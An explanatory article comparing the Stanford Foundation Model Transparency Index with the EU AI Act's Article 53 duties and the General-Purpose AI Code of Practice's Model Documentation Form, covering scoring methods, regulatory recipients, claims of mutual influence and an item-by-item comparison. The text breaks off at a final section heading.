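# The Stanford Foundation Model Transparency Index and the transparency chapter of the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

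## What the Index and the Code's transparency chapter are

A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data and usable for many tasks, such as writing, coding or translation. European Union law calls nearly the same thing a general-purpose AI model. Outsiders often know little about what went into these models, how their developers tested them or who uses them. Two recent efforts address this. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a Stanford-led research group has published since 2023, scores AI companies on what they tell the public. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, has a transparency chapter built around a Model Documentation Form. Companies that sign the Code use the form to record facts about their models, mainly for regulators and for firms that build on those models. Rishi Bommasani leads the Index and was vice-chair of the working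 group that wrote the chapter.

### The Index

The Index consists of 100 yes-or-no criteria, called indicators. A company's score is the number of indicators that its public disclosures satisfy, so publishing an organisation chart of the staff who build the model counts as much as publishing the amount of computation used to train it.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) groups its indicators into three domains that follow the supply chain. The 34 upstream indicators cover what went into the model, including the sources of the training data, the pay and location of the people who produced some of that data, the hardware, the energy and the cost. Another 30 cover the model itself and its release, including its size and architecture, the tests of its capabilities and risks, and the terms of use. The 36 downstream indicators cover what happens after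 release, from the number of users to the enforcement of usage rules and the protection of whistleblowers. Each indicator has a definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a sufficient disclosure.

A company can sometimes earn a point without disclosing the fact in question. Some companies train their models on another firm's cloud servers and would need that firm's data to report energy use. Since 2025, such a company can earn the point by stating publicly that it lacks the figure and naming who has it. For data sources, the team now asks only for the five largest of each kind.

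The team has changed how it collects information over the three editions. In October 2023 it searched public material on ten companies and scored what it found. For the May 2024 edition it asked companies to write reports addressing every indicator, and 14 did. The team publishes these reports, so companies could use them to disclose information that had not been public, and they did so for 16.6 indicators on average. In 2025 the team approached 23 companies, and only seven agreed to write reports: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. Each chose its flagship model as of May 2025. The team wrote its own reports on six more companies that it considered too important to leave out (Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI). It did not score the other ten, which included Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia.

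For the six team-prepared reports, researchers searched company websites, technical papers and regulatory filings, and used an AI agent to search the same kinds of material. The agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed on 8 to 17 indicators per company, evidently because public disclosures are scattered enough that a careful human search overlooks some of them. The agent also missed some information and returned some that was irrelevant, so people reviewed everything it found.

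Two team members then independently scored each of the 13 companies on every indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions, up from about 85% in both earlier editions, and settled the remaining 138 by discussion. This agreement rate is good evidence that the scorers read the criteria consistently, but it has no bearing on whether the criteria are the right ones.

Every company, including those that had not written a report, then received its draft scores and had a week to give a first response. Many followed up with long email exchanges and meetings. Companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators, which raised the average score by 9.71 points, almost a quarter of the final average of 40.69. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that a score partly reflects how much effort a company puts into the exercise.

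Comparing scores across years needs care. The first two editions used the same 100 indicators, though they gathered information differently. For 2025 the team kept only 9 indicators unchanged, wrote 55 new ones, and produced the other 36 by modifying, splitting or merging old ones, often making them stricter. Under the old rules a company could earn a point for a vague description of its model's capabilities, such as "text generation". Now it has to list the capabilities it specifically optimised for in the later stages of training. The headline finding on the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), is that companies "score worse this year", with the mean down 17 points. Some of that fall may be real, but the indicators and the group of companies both changed, so the difference in scores doesn't directly measure the change in transparency.

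### The duties in the AI Act

The Code is based on the AI Act, the EU regulation that entered into force in August 2024. Article 53(1) of the Act places four duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and the transparency chapter covers those in points (a) and (b). The European Commission's *Article 53*, an official copy of the text as of 27 July 2026, gives the current wording.

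Point (a) requires a provider to draw up technical documentation of its model, covering the training and testing process and the results of evaluations, and to keep it up to date. The provider must give the documentation on request to the AI Office (the Commission body that supervises these providers) and to national competent authorities (the member states' regulators under the Act). Annex XI sets the minimum contents. Providers must include the items in its first section "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model" (quoted from the unofficial copy, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI*). The second section applies only to models with systemic risk, broadly the most advanced ones, and the Code covers it in a different chapter.

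Point (b) concerns downstream providers, the firms that build a general-purpose model into their own AI systems. They must receive enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do and to meet their own obligations under the Act. The minimum list, in the European Commission's *Annex XII*, includes:

- the intended tasks and the acceptable use policy
- the release date and the licence
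- the architecture and the number of parameters
- the type and origin of the training data, and how the provider curated it

Providers can still protect trade secrets and intellectual property when they supply this information. Neither point (a) nor point (b) requires them to publish any of it.

Article 53(2) exempts some open-source models from both points. The licence must let people access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the provider must publish the weights (the numbers that training produces) and information on the model's architecture and use. A model with downloadable weights but a restrictive licence does not qualify. Models with systemic risk are not exempt either. According to the European Commission, the Act presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities that make it a systemic-risk model if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic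 steps). The developer of a smaller open-source model may therefore not have to give regulators any documentation under point (a), but the Index team can still score it like any other company.

### The training data summary

Point (d) of the same article does require every provider to publish a summary of the content it used to train its model, following an AI Office template. This summary is separate from the Form. The duty applies whether or not a provider has signed the Code, and open-source developers are not exempt.

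The template dates from 24 July 2025, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes it as a "common minimal baseline". It has three parts. The first identifies the provider and the model and gives the types of training content, with sizes in broad ranges. The second lists the provider's sources: public and private datasets, material scraped from the web, user data and synthetic data. For scraped material, the provider must name its crawlers and list the top 10% of domains it scraped, with a lighter rule for small firms. The third part covers data processing, including the removal of illegal content.

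The level of detail varies by type of source because the European Commission wanted to protect trade secrets. A provider must post the summary on its website, and wherever else it publicly distributes the model, no later than the day the model goes on the EU market. If it trains the model on more data afterwards, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

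### The transparency chapter and the Form

The AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts to draft the Code, and the process had more than 1,400 participants. The finished text has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025) has a single commitment, to documentation, with three measures.

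Measure 1.1 requires a signatory to document at least everything the Form lists by the time it places a model on the EU market. The signatory may record this information in the Form or in another format. It must update the documentation when relevant facts change, and keep old versions until ten years after the model went on the market.

Measure 1.2 covers sharing the documentation. Three columns of tick-boxes in the Form show whether each item is intended for the AI Office, national competent authorities, downstream providers or some combination of them. The AI Office and national authorities receive their items only on request, and national authorities must make their requests through the AI Office. The regulator must state the legal basis and purpose of each request, and may ask only for what is strictly necessary for its task at the time. All recipients must keep what they receive confidential.

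Downstream providers are in a better position, at least on paper. Under a note at the top of the Form, signatories should proactively give them the items meant for them. But under Measure 1.2, signatories publish contact details through which downstream providers can "request access", so some providers may have to ask in practice. Downstream providers can also request further information they need, and the signatory normally has 14 days to supply it.

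The chapter requires signatories to make only those contact details public. It encourages them to consider whether they can also disclose the documentation, in whole or in part, but a signatory that publishes none of it still complies.

Measure 1.3 requires signatories to check the quality of the documentation, protect it from unintended changes and retain it as evidence of compliance.

### What signing involves

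A company that signs the Code uses it to show that it complies with the Act. The European Commission maintains that the Code adds no obligations to those in the law. A company that does not sign has the same duties under Article 53 and must show by other adequate means that it meets them. One way is a gap analysis, which compares the company's own measures with those in the Code. The Commission warns that companies that do not sign may receive more requests for information.

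A company that signs the Code benefits from supervision focused on whether it follows the Code, but it does not get immunity, because adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. It can withdraw its signature at any time, or leave out a chapter and lose the benefit for that part. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency duties. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the official page for the Code, lists 21 other signatories.

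### Dates, and what changed in 2026

The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. The duties in Article 53 have applied since 2 August 2025 to models put on the market on or after that date. Providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The AI Office promised that, for the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. The Commission has had the power to impose fines since 2 August 2026. A company that fails to publish a training data summary risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

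A week before that date, the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026. The official copy of Article 53 marks no changes from it, so the documentation duties, the open-source exemption and the training data summary all stand. The amendment did remove the Commission's power to approve a code of practice through an implementing act, a form of binding EU legislation, on the ground that codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity. Companies can still rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate, and the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that this one is.

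The Omnibus also postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that can affect health, safety or fundamental rights, to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Checking such systems is the main reason the chapter gives for national authorities to ask for a model's documentation, so they will probably have few occasions to see the Form until those rules apply.

### Public disclosure and named recipients

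The Index and the Form cover many of the same subjects for different readers. A company earns an Index point only for information that anyone can read, whereas the information in the Form goes to the recipients ticked beside each item. For example, both cover the energy consumed in training, but the Form's entry is intended for the AI Office and national authorities. A signatory that records the figure accurately and supplies it whenever the AI Office asks, but never publishes it, meets the chapter's requirements for that item and scores zero on the Index's indicator. A company can therefore have a complete Form and a low Index score, and the public cannot tell whether the Form is complete unless the company publishes it.

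## What the record shows about influence between the two

Wan and colleagues write that the 2023 Index "was incorporated into major AI policy efforts", giving the AI Act's transparency requirements as an example. If that is right, the Index helped shape the duties the Form is based on. They cite nothing for this claim, though they cite news articles for the press coverage mentioned in the same sentence. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which houses the Index, published several analyses of the Act in 2023 and 2024. These allow a partial check, and they support a weaker claim than the paper's.

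### The Parliament's draft came first

The European Parliament adopted its version of the AI Act in June 2023, four months before the first Index. A day later, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023) published *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?*, which assessed ten providers against that version. They found 22 requirements for providers in the draft and assessed the 12 they could judge from public information. These covered training data (three requirements), computing resources (two), the model itself (four) and its deployment (three). They scored each requirement from 0 to 4, so the maximum was 48.

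Only Hugging Face, for the BigScience project, reached 75% of the maximum score, with 36 of 48 points. AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Anthropic scored below 25%. Providers did worst on copyrighted data, energy, risk mitigation and evaluation. The group still thought the requirements were feasible, because taking the better of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's scores on each requirement gave a total of 42. It also warned that full compliance would be harder than the scores implied, because the 12 requirements left out some of the most demanding ones. These findings are now out of date, since both the companies and the law have changed.

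The list of requirements matters more here than the scores. The Parliament's draft already called on providers to disclose their models' training data, computing power and performance on standard benchmarks. The Index later included indicators on all three, so these duties can't have come from the Index.

Some influence probably also ran the other way, from the draft AI Act to the Index. The four people who wrote the June check later co-wrote the first Index, and they had described the check as the start of a broader initiative to assess providers' transparency. Both the check and the Index scored ten organisations on their flagship models, using public information. Stanford CRFM's paper on the first edition listed the EU among the governments that had already acted on foundation models, and linked to the Parliament's announcement. But the team said it built the indicators on earlier research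 into the transparency of AI and other digital technologies, so the draft Act was at most one source among several.

### The December 2023 proposal

The Parliament still had to agree a final text with the Council, which represents the member states. Bommasani, Hau and colleagues wrote in *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (August 2024) that the Stanford group "extensively engaged with EU legislators" in the months after its June check. By December the first Index was out and the negotiations had stalled over foundation models. France, Germany and Italy wanted "mandatory self-regulation" with minimal requirements, while the Spanish presidency of the Council wanted two tiers of duties.

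Stanford CRFM then published a detailed proposal for the Act. Under the proposal, every commercial provider would publish a transparency report on its website, in an EU database, and through every channel it used to distribute the model. Providers of models with a large impact on society would have further duties, including giving access to independent auditors.

The group named its sources for many of the items. For the basic tier, these were mostly the Parliament's amendments, and the group described that tier's transparency requirements as the Parliament's own, slightly modified for clarity and precision. For a few items, it cited the Index by indicator number. These were indicator 68 (distribution channels) and, in the upper tier, indicators 52 (evaluating unintentional harm) and 54 (evaluating intentional harm).

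The proposal also used the Index as evidence. One of the group's five reasons for imposing transparency duties on all foundation models was that the Index had found the industry opaque. The Index could plausibly have influenced the Act this way, since low scores would have helped anyone arguing for detailed rules while three large member states were resisting them. But it would have affected whether the Act included transparency duties more than what those duties contained.

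The final Act resembles the proposal in places. Both have two tiers and a near-exemption for some developers, and both drop the Parliament's specific reference to copyright from the training data summary. These similarities are weak evidence of influence, because the group wrote the proposal as a compromise between the negotiators' positions, and the final law was also one. The Commission and Spain were already backing two tiers. The Act omits most of the group's distinctive ideas. The group wanted to set the upper tier by a model's demonstrated impact, but the Act's default measure is training compute. The Act also lacks the proposal's access for third-party auditors and its system for outsiders to report harm.

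### How far the Act and the Index overlap

In February 2024, when the Act had been agreed but was not yet in force, *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2024) proposed that companies publish regular reports covering all of the original 100 indicators. To assess how far such reports would also serve for compliance, the paper counted how many of the indicators overlapped with six government policies.

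A single annotator coded each policy. An indicator counted as covered if the policy had a requirement on the same subject, directed it at foundation model developers and explicitly called for transparency or information sharing. Disclosure to a regulator or another company counted, as did disclosure to the public.

| Policy | Date | Upstream | Model | Downstream | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
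| US White House voluntary commitments | July and September 2023 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Canada's voluntary code of conduct | September 2023 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| G7 code of conduct | October 2023 | 0 | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| US executive order on AI | October 2023 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| US AI Foundation Model Transparency Act (a bill) | December 2023 | 10 | 7 | 3 | 20 |
| EU AI Act | agreed December 2023 | 9 | 13 | 8 | 30 |

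Of the six policies, the AI Act overlaps most with the Index, at 30 indicators. Twelve of those appear in none of the other five policies, including energy use, the duration of development and the model's licence. None of the six covers the labour behind training data, such as wages and working conditions. The Act also includes some items that the original Index did not, such as the release date and the maximum length of input.

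The figure of 30 is one annotator's estimate, so there is no measure of agreement between annotators. Bommasani and colleagues say they were conservative because nobody yet knew how regulators would interpret the Act. Their text gives an average overlap of 10 across the six policies, but the totals in their table average almost 14. This discrepancy doesn't affect the AI Act's total, which matches the indicator-by-indicator list in the appendix.

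The count measures similarity, which can arise without influence. The White House commitments and Canada's code overlap with 7 and 9 indicators respectively, though both came out before the first Index. People listing what AI companies should disclose will tend to think of many of the same things. The two policies with the most overlap came after the Index, which fits the team's claim. But they are also the only legislation in the set, and the EU one developed from a draft that predates the Index. A better test would apply the same coding to the Parliament's June 2023 draft and see which of the 30 items entered the text only after October. The February paper does not include that comparison.

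The indicators that the December proposal cited by number don't establish that the Index had influence either. The annotators found that the Act covers distribution channels and evaluations of intentional harm, but not evaluations of unintentional harm. But the US executive order also covers distribution channels, and five of the six policies cover intentional harm, so the negotiators could have arrived at either item without the Index.

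### Who receives the information

The August 2024 analysis raises a more serious problem for the claim. The group found 25 requirements on general-purpose AI in the final Act. It classified each as a disclosure or a substantive duty (one that requires the provider to do something other than disclose) and recorded which providers had to comply. For disclosures, it also recorded whether the information went to governments, downstream providers or the public.

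Most of the 25 were disclosures to governments or downstream providers, and usually both received the same information. The training data summary was the only disclosure specific to general-purpose AI that went to the public. The Parliament's draft and the Stanford proposal had both emphasised public disclosure. Bommasani and colleagues discussed this change under the heading "Transparency for whom?" and worried that disclosure might not lead to much more accountability when so few people could see the information.

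They found that the three texts largely agreed on what providers should disclose, setting aside who should receive it. So the Act covers many of the Index's subjects, most of which the Parliament had already raised, but it mostly omits public disclosure, the only kind the Index counts. It would be fairer to say that the Index supplied evidence and some suggestions to a debate in which its authors took part than to say that it was "incorporated".

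Even this milder version rests on the Stanford group's own account. Drafting notes, consultation replies or interviews with negotiators might confirm that the Index changed something in the text, but Wan and colleagues cite none. The group's 2023 and 2024 publications also do not quote any legislator or official who credits the Index. The claim is therefore unconfirmed, but it may still be true, because lobbying and expert advice often leave little trace in public documents.

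### Bommasani's two roles

Rishi Bommasani was leading the Index while he and Nuria Oliver, a computer scientist, led the work on the Code's transparency section. Both signed the note that opens that section in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from March 2025, Oliver as co-chair of Working Group 1 and Bommasani as vice-chair.

Wan and colleagues disclose Bommasani's role in both projects in a footnote to their discussion of the Act. The footnote identifies Bommasani as one of the Code's authors and a leader of the Index, but does not mention the position of vice-chair or the transparency chapter. The paper also has a conflict-of-interest statement, which the team describes as deliberately expansive, but its entries for individuals cover only ties to companies. Bommasani's entry records no affiliation with any company that the Index scored and does not mention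 the Code, so a reader who checks only that statement would miss the connection. The connection is relevant because Wan and colleagues also compare the scores of companies that signed the Code with those that did not, and predict that the Code may encourage more public disclosure.

Bommasani's two roles show that someone with detailed knowledge of the Index helped lead the drafting of the Form, but not that any particular entry came from the Index. The Form had to follow Annexes XI and XII of the Act, which legislators had already settled, and Bommasani was only one of the experts who drafted the Code. The limits of the role are clearest on public disclosure. Bommasani's group had criticised the Act for requiring so little of it, yet the third draft only encourages signatories to consider disclosing information publicly. Wan and colleagues explain that the Code could not require more because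 of "the limits of the AI Act".

One detail in the draft Form comes closer to showing Stanford's influence. Some providers can't estimate the energy used in training because a cloud or hardware company holds the necessary data. On the draft Form, such a provider would state what type of information it lacks. Stanford CRFM's December 2023 proposal let a provider in this position name the operator and location of the hardware instead. The 2025 Index makes a similar allowance.

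The resemblance hints at influence, but the problem is obvious to any company that rents its servers. Wan and colleagues say they changed the Index's rule partly because of conversations with companies. Companies also took part in drafting the Code, so both teams could easily have heard the same complaint.

### EU rules in the 2025 indicators

The clearest evidence is of the EU influencing the Index. Wan and colleagues state that they deliberately aligned the 2025 indicators with the categories in the AI Office's template for the training data summary. The section on acquiring data has separate indicators for public datasets, web crawling, data from users, licensed data, new data made by people, and synthetic data. The team also drew on other EU law, citing the 2016 data protection regulation among its reasons for the indicators on usage data, and the transparency rules for social media platforms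 among its reasons for those on acceptable use.

The team designed the indicators between January and March 2025, and outside reviewers and the Index's advisory board examined them in March and April. Companies wrote their reports in May and June, but the AI Office did not publish the final template until 24 July. The team therefore probably worked from an earlier version of the template's categories, although the paper does not identify which one. Changing the indicators to match the final text would have meant changing the questions after companies had answered them.

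The Form first appeared in the Code's third draft, in March 2025, while the Index team was finishing its indicators and sending them out for review. Neither text was complete while the other team was working, so the order of publication is weak evidence of who borrowed from whom.

The two texts also have a common point of reference on training data, the template that the AI Office was still preparing at the time of the third draft. Under the third draft, signatories may need to reuse some of the information they document, in summarised form, for that template. The draft's list of data sources is close to the Index's: public datasets, web crawling, licensed or purchased private data, user data, data annotation or creation, and synthetic data. When an indicator and a Form entry match on these categories, both may reflect the AI Office's work on the template. If so, the match is not evidence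 that the Index shaped the Form, or the reverse.

Wan and colleagues expect the legal duty to publish a summary to raise Index scores from 2026 onwards. They wrote the data indicators to fit the template for that summary, so a company that publishes a thorough one will probably earn some of those points. A rise in these scores would then be evidence of the effect of the legal duty, not of the Code.

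## The Form and the Index's indicators compared item by item

The final *Model Documentation Form* has more than 30 entries, from the provider's legal name to the energy used in training. Most entries that call for a written description have a recommended length, from 20 words for the model's architecture to 400 for the training process. How much detail a signatory has to give often depends on who will receive the information.

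### Who receives what

The AI Office gets the most exact figures. A signatory gives it the number of parameters to at least two significant figures, while national authorities and downstream providers get one of eight ranges, the highest being above a trillion. For the amount of data, the AI Office gets two significant figures and national authorities get one. For training time, the AI Office gets the number of days training took and the total days of chip time, by type of chip, while national authorities get a range, such as one to three months.

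Downstream providers mostly get practical information, including the model's inputs and outputs, licence type and intended uses. Three entries are for them alone: the technical means of building the model into a system, and the hardware and software needed to run it. They also learn the types and origins of the data and how the provider processed it, but get none of the figures on data size, training time, computation or energy. Only regulators get the entry on how much computation the model needs for a standard task, though a firm choosing between models might want it to estimate running costs.

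### Where the two texts overlap

Very little commentary compares the Form with the Index directly. Wan and colleagues discuss the Code in a few paragraphs about scores and incentives, not individual entries. The Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit that commented on three rounds of drafts, published a detailed critique of the transparency chapter, but the critique does not mention the Index. No one seems to have published a mapping between the Form and the 2025 indicators.

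The matches below are therefore interpretive, and another reader might match some items differently. The Index column follows the full scoring notes, which Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* reproduces beside IBM's answers. "Regulators" means the AI Office and national authorities, and "all" means those regulators plus downstream providers. Word counts are the Form's recommended lengths.

| Subject | What the Form requires | What an Index point requires | Who gets the Form entry | More demanding |
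|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model properties | Input and output types with maximum sizes, general architecture, parameters to two figures | Input and output types, components, architecture, parameters to one figure | All, but exact size only to the AI Office | Mixed |
| Detailed architecture | Key design specifications (100 words) | Enough detail for an outsider to implement the model | Regulators | Index |
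| Model dependencies | Names of any general-purpose models that the provider modified or fine-tuned | All models it derives from, and the method | All | Index |
| Data acquisition methods | Tick-boxes for six categories, plus a description (300 words) | Every method used, from a list of seven categories | Boxes to all, description to regulators | Form |
| Synthetic data sources | Models and methods that generated the data | The five largest sources | Regulators | About equal |
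| Data size | Training, testing and validation data, to two figures | Training data by type, to one figure | AI Office; one figure to national authorities | Form |
| Languages and subject areas | General description (200 words) | Percentages for each (two indicators) | Regulators | Index |
| Data processing | General description (300 words) | Every method, its purpose and its implementation (three indicators) | All | Index |
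| Training stages and objectives | Main stages, techniques and aims (400 words), plus reasons for key choices (200 words) | Every stage and its objective (two indicators) | Regulators | Form |
| Training time | Days elapsed and days of chip time, to one figure | The same, in similar units | AI Office; a range to national authorities | About equal |
| Training computation | Operations to two figures, with method | Operations to one figure, with method | AI Office; order of magnitude to national authorities | Form |
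| Training energy | Megawatt-hours to two figures, with method | Megawatt-hours to one figure, with method | Regulators | Form |
| Computation to run the model | Operations to two figures for a stated task and hardware | Operations and time, to one figure, for a stated task and hardware | Regulators | Mixed |
| Distribution channels | All channels in the EU, with the level of access | The five largest, and how the company ranked them | Regulators; a separate list to downstream providers | Form |
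| Licence and terms | Link to the licence, or a copy on request | Terms covering most of the main channels | Regulators; type of licence to downstream providers | About equal |
| Permitted uses | Acceptable use policy, plus either intended or restricted uses | Permitted, restricted and prohibited uses | All | Index |

The table pairs 20 of the 100 indicators with entries in the Form: 13 upstream, 6 in the model domain and 1 downstream. This total isn't comparable with the 2024 count of 30 overlaps, because that count matched the old indicators against the whole AI Act.

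A looser reading would add a few more indicators, such as the one on training hardware. The Form has no entry for the number of chips, but the AI Office could calculate the average number in use by dividing the days of chip time by the days elapsed. The Form's example has 4 × 10^5 days of Nvidia A100 time and 90 days of training, which gives about 4,400 chips, assuming they ran throughout.

The Form is generally stricter than the Index about numbers but less strict about descriptions. For data processing, for example, the Form requires a general description of steps such as cleaning the data, whereas the Index gives separate points for listing every method, explaining its purpose and describing how the company carried it out. IBM's description of how it carried out its methods covers eight steps and includes the thresholds for some filters.

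The Index is also broader on dependencies because it counts distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The Form's wording covers only modification or fine-tuning of a general-purpose model already on the market. A company that used distillation might therefore reasonably enter "N/A" on the Form, but would have to name the other model to earn the Index point.

### Training computation as an example

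The Form's entry on training computation gives 2.4 × 10^25 floating-point operations as an example. A signatory with such a model would give that figure to the AI Office and only the order of magnitude, 10^25, to national authorities. It would also explain to both how it measured or estimated the amount. It would not have to give downstream providers or the public any information on this item.

To earn the matching Index point, the company would have to publish the number to one significant figure, 2 × 10^25, and describe its method. The public would then have a less precise number than the AI Office but a more precise one than national authorities. If the company published only the order of magnitude, it probably wouldn't earn the point. If it published nothing, it would still comply with the Code but score zero on the indicator.

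The same problem affects other entries. A company that published exactly what it gives downstream providers would disclose its model's size only as a range, such as 100 to 500 billion parameters. The Index requires the size to one significant figure, and its indicator on basic properties is all or nothing, so the company would not earn the point. The points a company gains on the Index by publishing its Form would therefore depend heavily on which recipient's version it published.

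National authorities may also be unable to tell from the order of magnitude alone whether a model is above the Act's 10^25 threshold. The Form does not specify how to round, and if signatories round to the nearest power of ten, 8 × 10^24 and 2.4 × 10^25 both become 10^25. This probably matters little in practice, because the AI Office supervises these models and could tell the two apart.

Unlike the Form, the Index has a second indicator on computation, which covers everything used to build the model, including experiments. This total can be much larger than the computation used for final training. IBM reported 5.66 × 10^23 operations for the final training of one Granite model and 5.30 × 10^24, about nine times as many, for developing the whole Granite 3.0 family.

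### When a company lacks the energy data

Like the draft, the final Form allows a signatory to enter "N/A" for energy use if its cloud or hardware provider has the data needed for an estimate. The signatory must then state what type of information it lacks. The Index has a similar allowance that also covers carbon emissions and water use, neither of which is on the Form.

A company could satisfy both the Form and the Index in one sentence by naming its cloud provider and stating that the provider does not share data on electricity use. It would have to publish that sentence to earn the Index point.

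Neither text excuses a company that could estimate the figure, and a rough estimate takes little data. Stanford CRFM records that IBM multiplied 832,102 hours of chip time by 700 watts per chip, then by 1.3 to allow for the data centre's other electricity use, and got 757 megawatt-hours. A company that rents its chips knows how many hours it paid for and can look up the chips' power rating. It would probably lack only the data centre multiplier, for which it could use a typical value. The AI Office would have good reason to question an "N/A" from such a company.

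### What only the Form covers

Several entries on the Form have no counterpart in the Index. Many of them help regulators identify a model or help other firms use it:

- the date the model went on the EU market
- evidence that a copy of the model is authentic, such as a secure hash (a digital fingerprint of the file)
- the hardware and software needed to run the model
- the types of AI system that firms can or should not build with it
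- how the provider obtained the rights to third-party data, unless the public training data summary already covers this

The Form also has entries for any measures the provider took to detect unsuitable data sources and address bias. Unsuitable sources include illegal content, child sexual abuse material, non-consensual intimate images and personal data that the provider could not lawfully process.

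The Index covers these measures only indirectly. A company that filters out abuse images should list this among its data processing methods, and the scoring notes give it as an example. But a company without a filter can still earn all three data processing points by describing the methods it does use. The Form can therefore give regulators information about these measures that a perfect Index score would not guarantee.

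### What only the Index covers

The Index covers many more items that are missing from the Form than the other way round. Among the upstream indicators, the Form has no entry for the cost of the model, the company that supplied the computing power, the names of the main data sources, or what the developer paid for licensed data. Of the 36 downstream indicators, only the one on permitted uses has a close match in the Form, which has nothing on the number of queries or users, government contracts, the reporting of misuse, or whistleblower protection.

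The Form and the Index differ because they serve different purposes. The Form follows annexes that list facts about a model, whereas Wan and colleagues deliberately added indicators about the companies themselves to the Index. A regulator checking a medical product built on a model has little need to know how the developer is organised.

The Index has five indicators on risks, five on measures to reduce them and one on the thresholds at which a company would delay or change a release. The Form leaves out these subjects because the Code deals with them in its safety and security chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk. *Transparency Chapter*, an online copy of the Code's text hosted by the Future of Life Institute, an AI policy non-profit, refers readers to Measure 10.1 of the safety and security chapter for the extra documentation required for those models.

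This leaves a gap for less advanced models. The Form has no entry for test results, even those of capability tests, although Article 53(1)(a) requires providers to include evaluation results in their documentation. The AI Office could still request test results if it or a national authority needs them.

Some facts missing from the Form become public through the separate training data summary, which providers must publish. The Index has an indicator on the names of web crawlers and how website owners can opt out, and the summary also covers crawlers. In its summary for Gemini, Google (2026) links to a list of its crawlers and gives January 2025 as the knowledge cut-off for Gemini 3 Pro. Its answer on the crawlers' purposes is vague. It mentions search indexes, other products and "analysis", but not the training of AI models.

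### Vague descriptions and missing workers

ODI criticises the Form for relying on open text boxes, which allow companies to give sparse answers. ODI gives the example of the entry for "a general description of the scope and main characteristics" of the data. It would prefer specific criteria and predefined subject areas.

The Index is closer to what ODI wants here. A signatory could complete the Form's entry without giving any percentages, whereas a company earns the Index's point on languages only if it gives the share of every language that makes up at least 1% of the text and explains how it identified the languages. A second point requires a breakdown by subject. IBM reported that about 80% of its non-code data was in English and that about 40% of its data concerned finance and business.

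The criticism is weaker for data acquisition methods, where the Form has tick-boxes. In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, Google says it uses "most of these industry methods" and then describes its training data in general terms. In Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, the answer is a sentence from OpenAI's documentation about public, partner and user data. Neither company earned the point. On the Form, both would have to tick the categories that applied, so regulators and downstream providers would get a clearer answer than the public did.

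The AI Office can also ask for more information if a description is not detailed enough for its purposes. Comparing many companies' answers would take more work, because signatories can document their models in any format. ODI recommends machine-readable documentation partly for this reason.

ODI also wants more information about the people who work on training data, including the names of the organisations that curate and label it. The third draft of the Code listed data annotation or creation among the sources of data, but the final Form has no tick-box for it. Instead, signatories describe the "methods and resources used to annotate data" in a 300-word entry that also covers how they obtained and selected the data, and they don't have to state what the workers earned.

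The Index has an indicator on this. A company earns the point by disclosing the workers' pay, the countries where at least a quarter of them are located and any protections they have. It can also earn the point by stating that it doesn't know, so even a full score may reveal little about working conditions.

Neither text meets ODI's proposal that responsible-AI researchers help assess a model's likely effects before release, with the findings made public. The Form has no entry for this. The Index has a point for disclosing which outside bodies evaluated the model before release, but a company can earn the point by disclosing that none did.

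### Whether companies should publish the Form

ODI's broadest objection is that signatories don't have to publish their documentation. It argues that researchers, journalists and civil society groups need the information too, and that future rules should require publication. Since the Code could not go beyond the Act, a binding duty to publish would probably need new legislation.

Regulators can't publish what they receive, because Article 78 of the Act requires them to keep it confidential. But the article does not stop a company from publishing its own documentation, which the Code encourages. ODI reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, was among the organisations that published reports in the EU's format soon after the Code came out.

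Wan and colleagues report that Anthropic gave the same reason for withholding information on 27 of the 100 indicators, which is that the information is proprietary and secrecy protects its competitive advantages and intellectual property. Google argues that disclosing details of training data could help people poison that data (tamper with it to corrupt the model). On environmental effects, it cites the lack of standard reporting methods.

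The environmental argument is weak because both the Form and the Index accept an estimate if the company explains its method. Data poisoning is a more serious concern, but it applies more to a detailed list of sources than to a total token count (tokens are the small pieces of text a model processes).

Google's most detailed argument concerns training computation. It says competitors could learn about its approach by combining the number of operations with the number of parameters, the architecture and a summary of the training data. It says malicious actors could also use this combination to reverse-engineer the model and find security weaknesses. The Form contains all of these facts, so the argument reasonably supports giving the complete document only to recipients who must keep it confidential. By signing the Code in full, Google committed to giving the AI Office these figures on request.

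The argument is less persuasive against publishing one rounded figure. The research group Epoch AI already publishes estimates of the computation behind leading models, so competitors have a rough idea. IBM's decision to publish a figure for its Granite model doesn't show that every company could do so without harm, because that figure is about a fortieth of the one in the Form's example, and a company with a much larger model may have more to lose.

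## What the scores of companies show about the Code's effect

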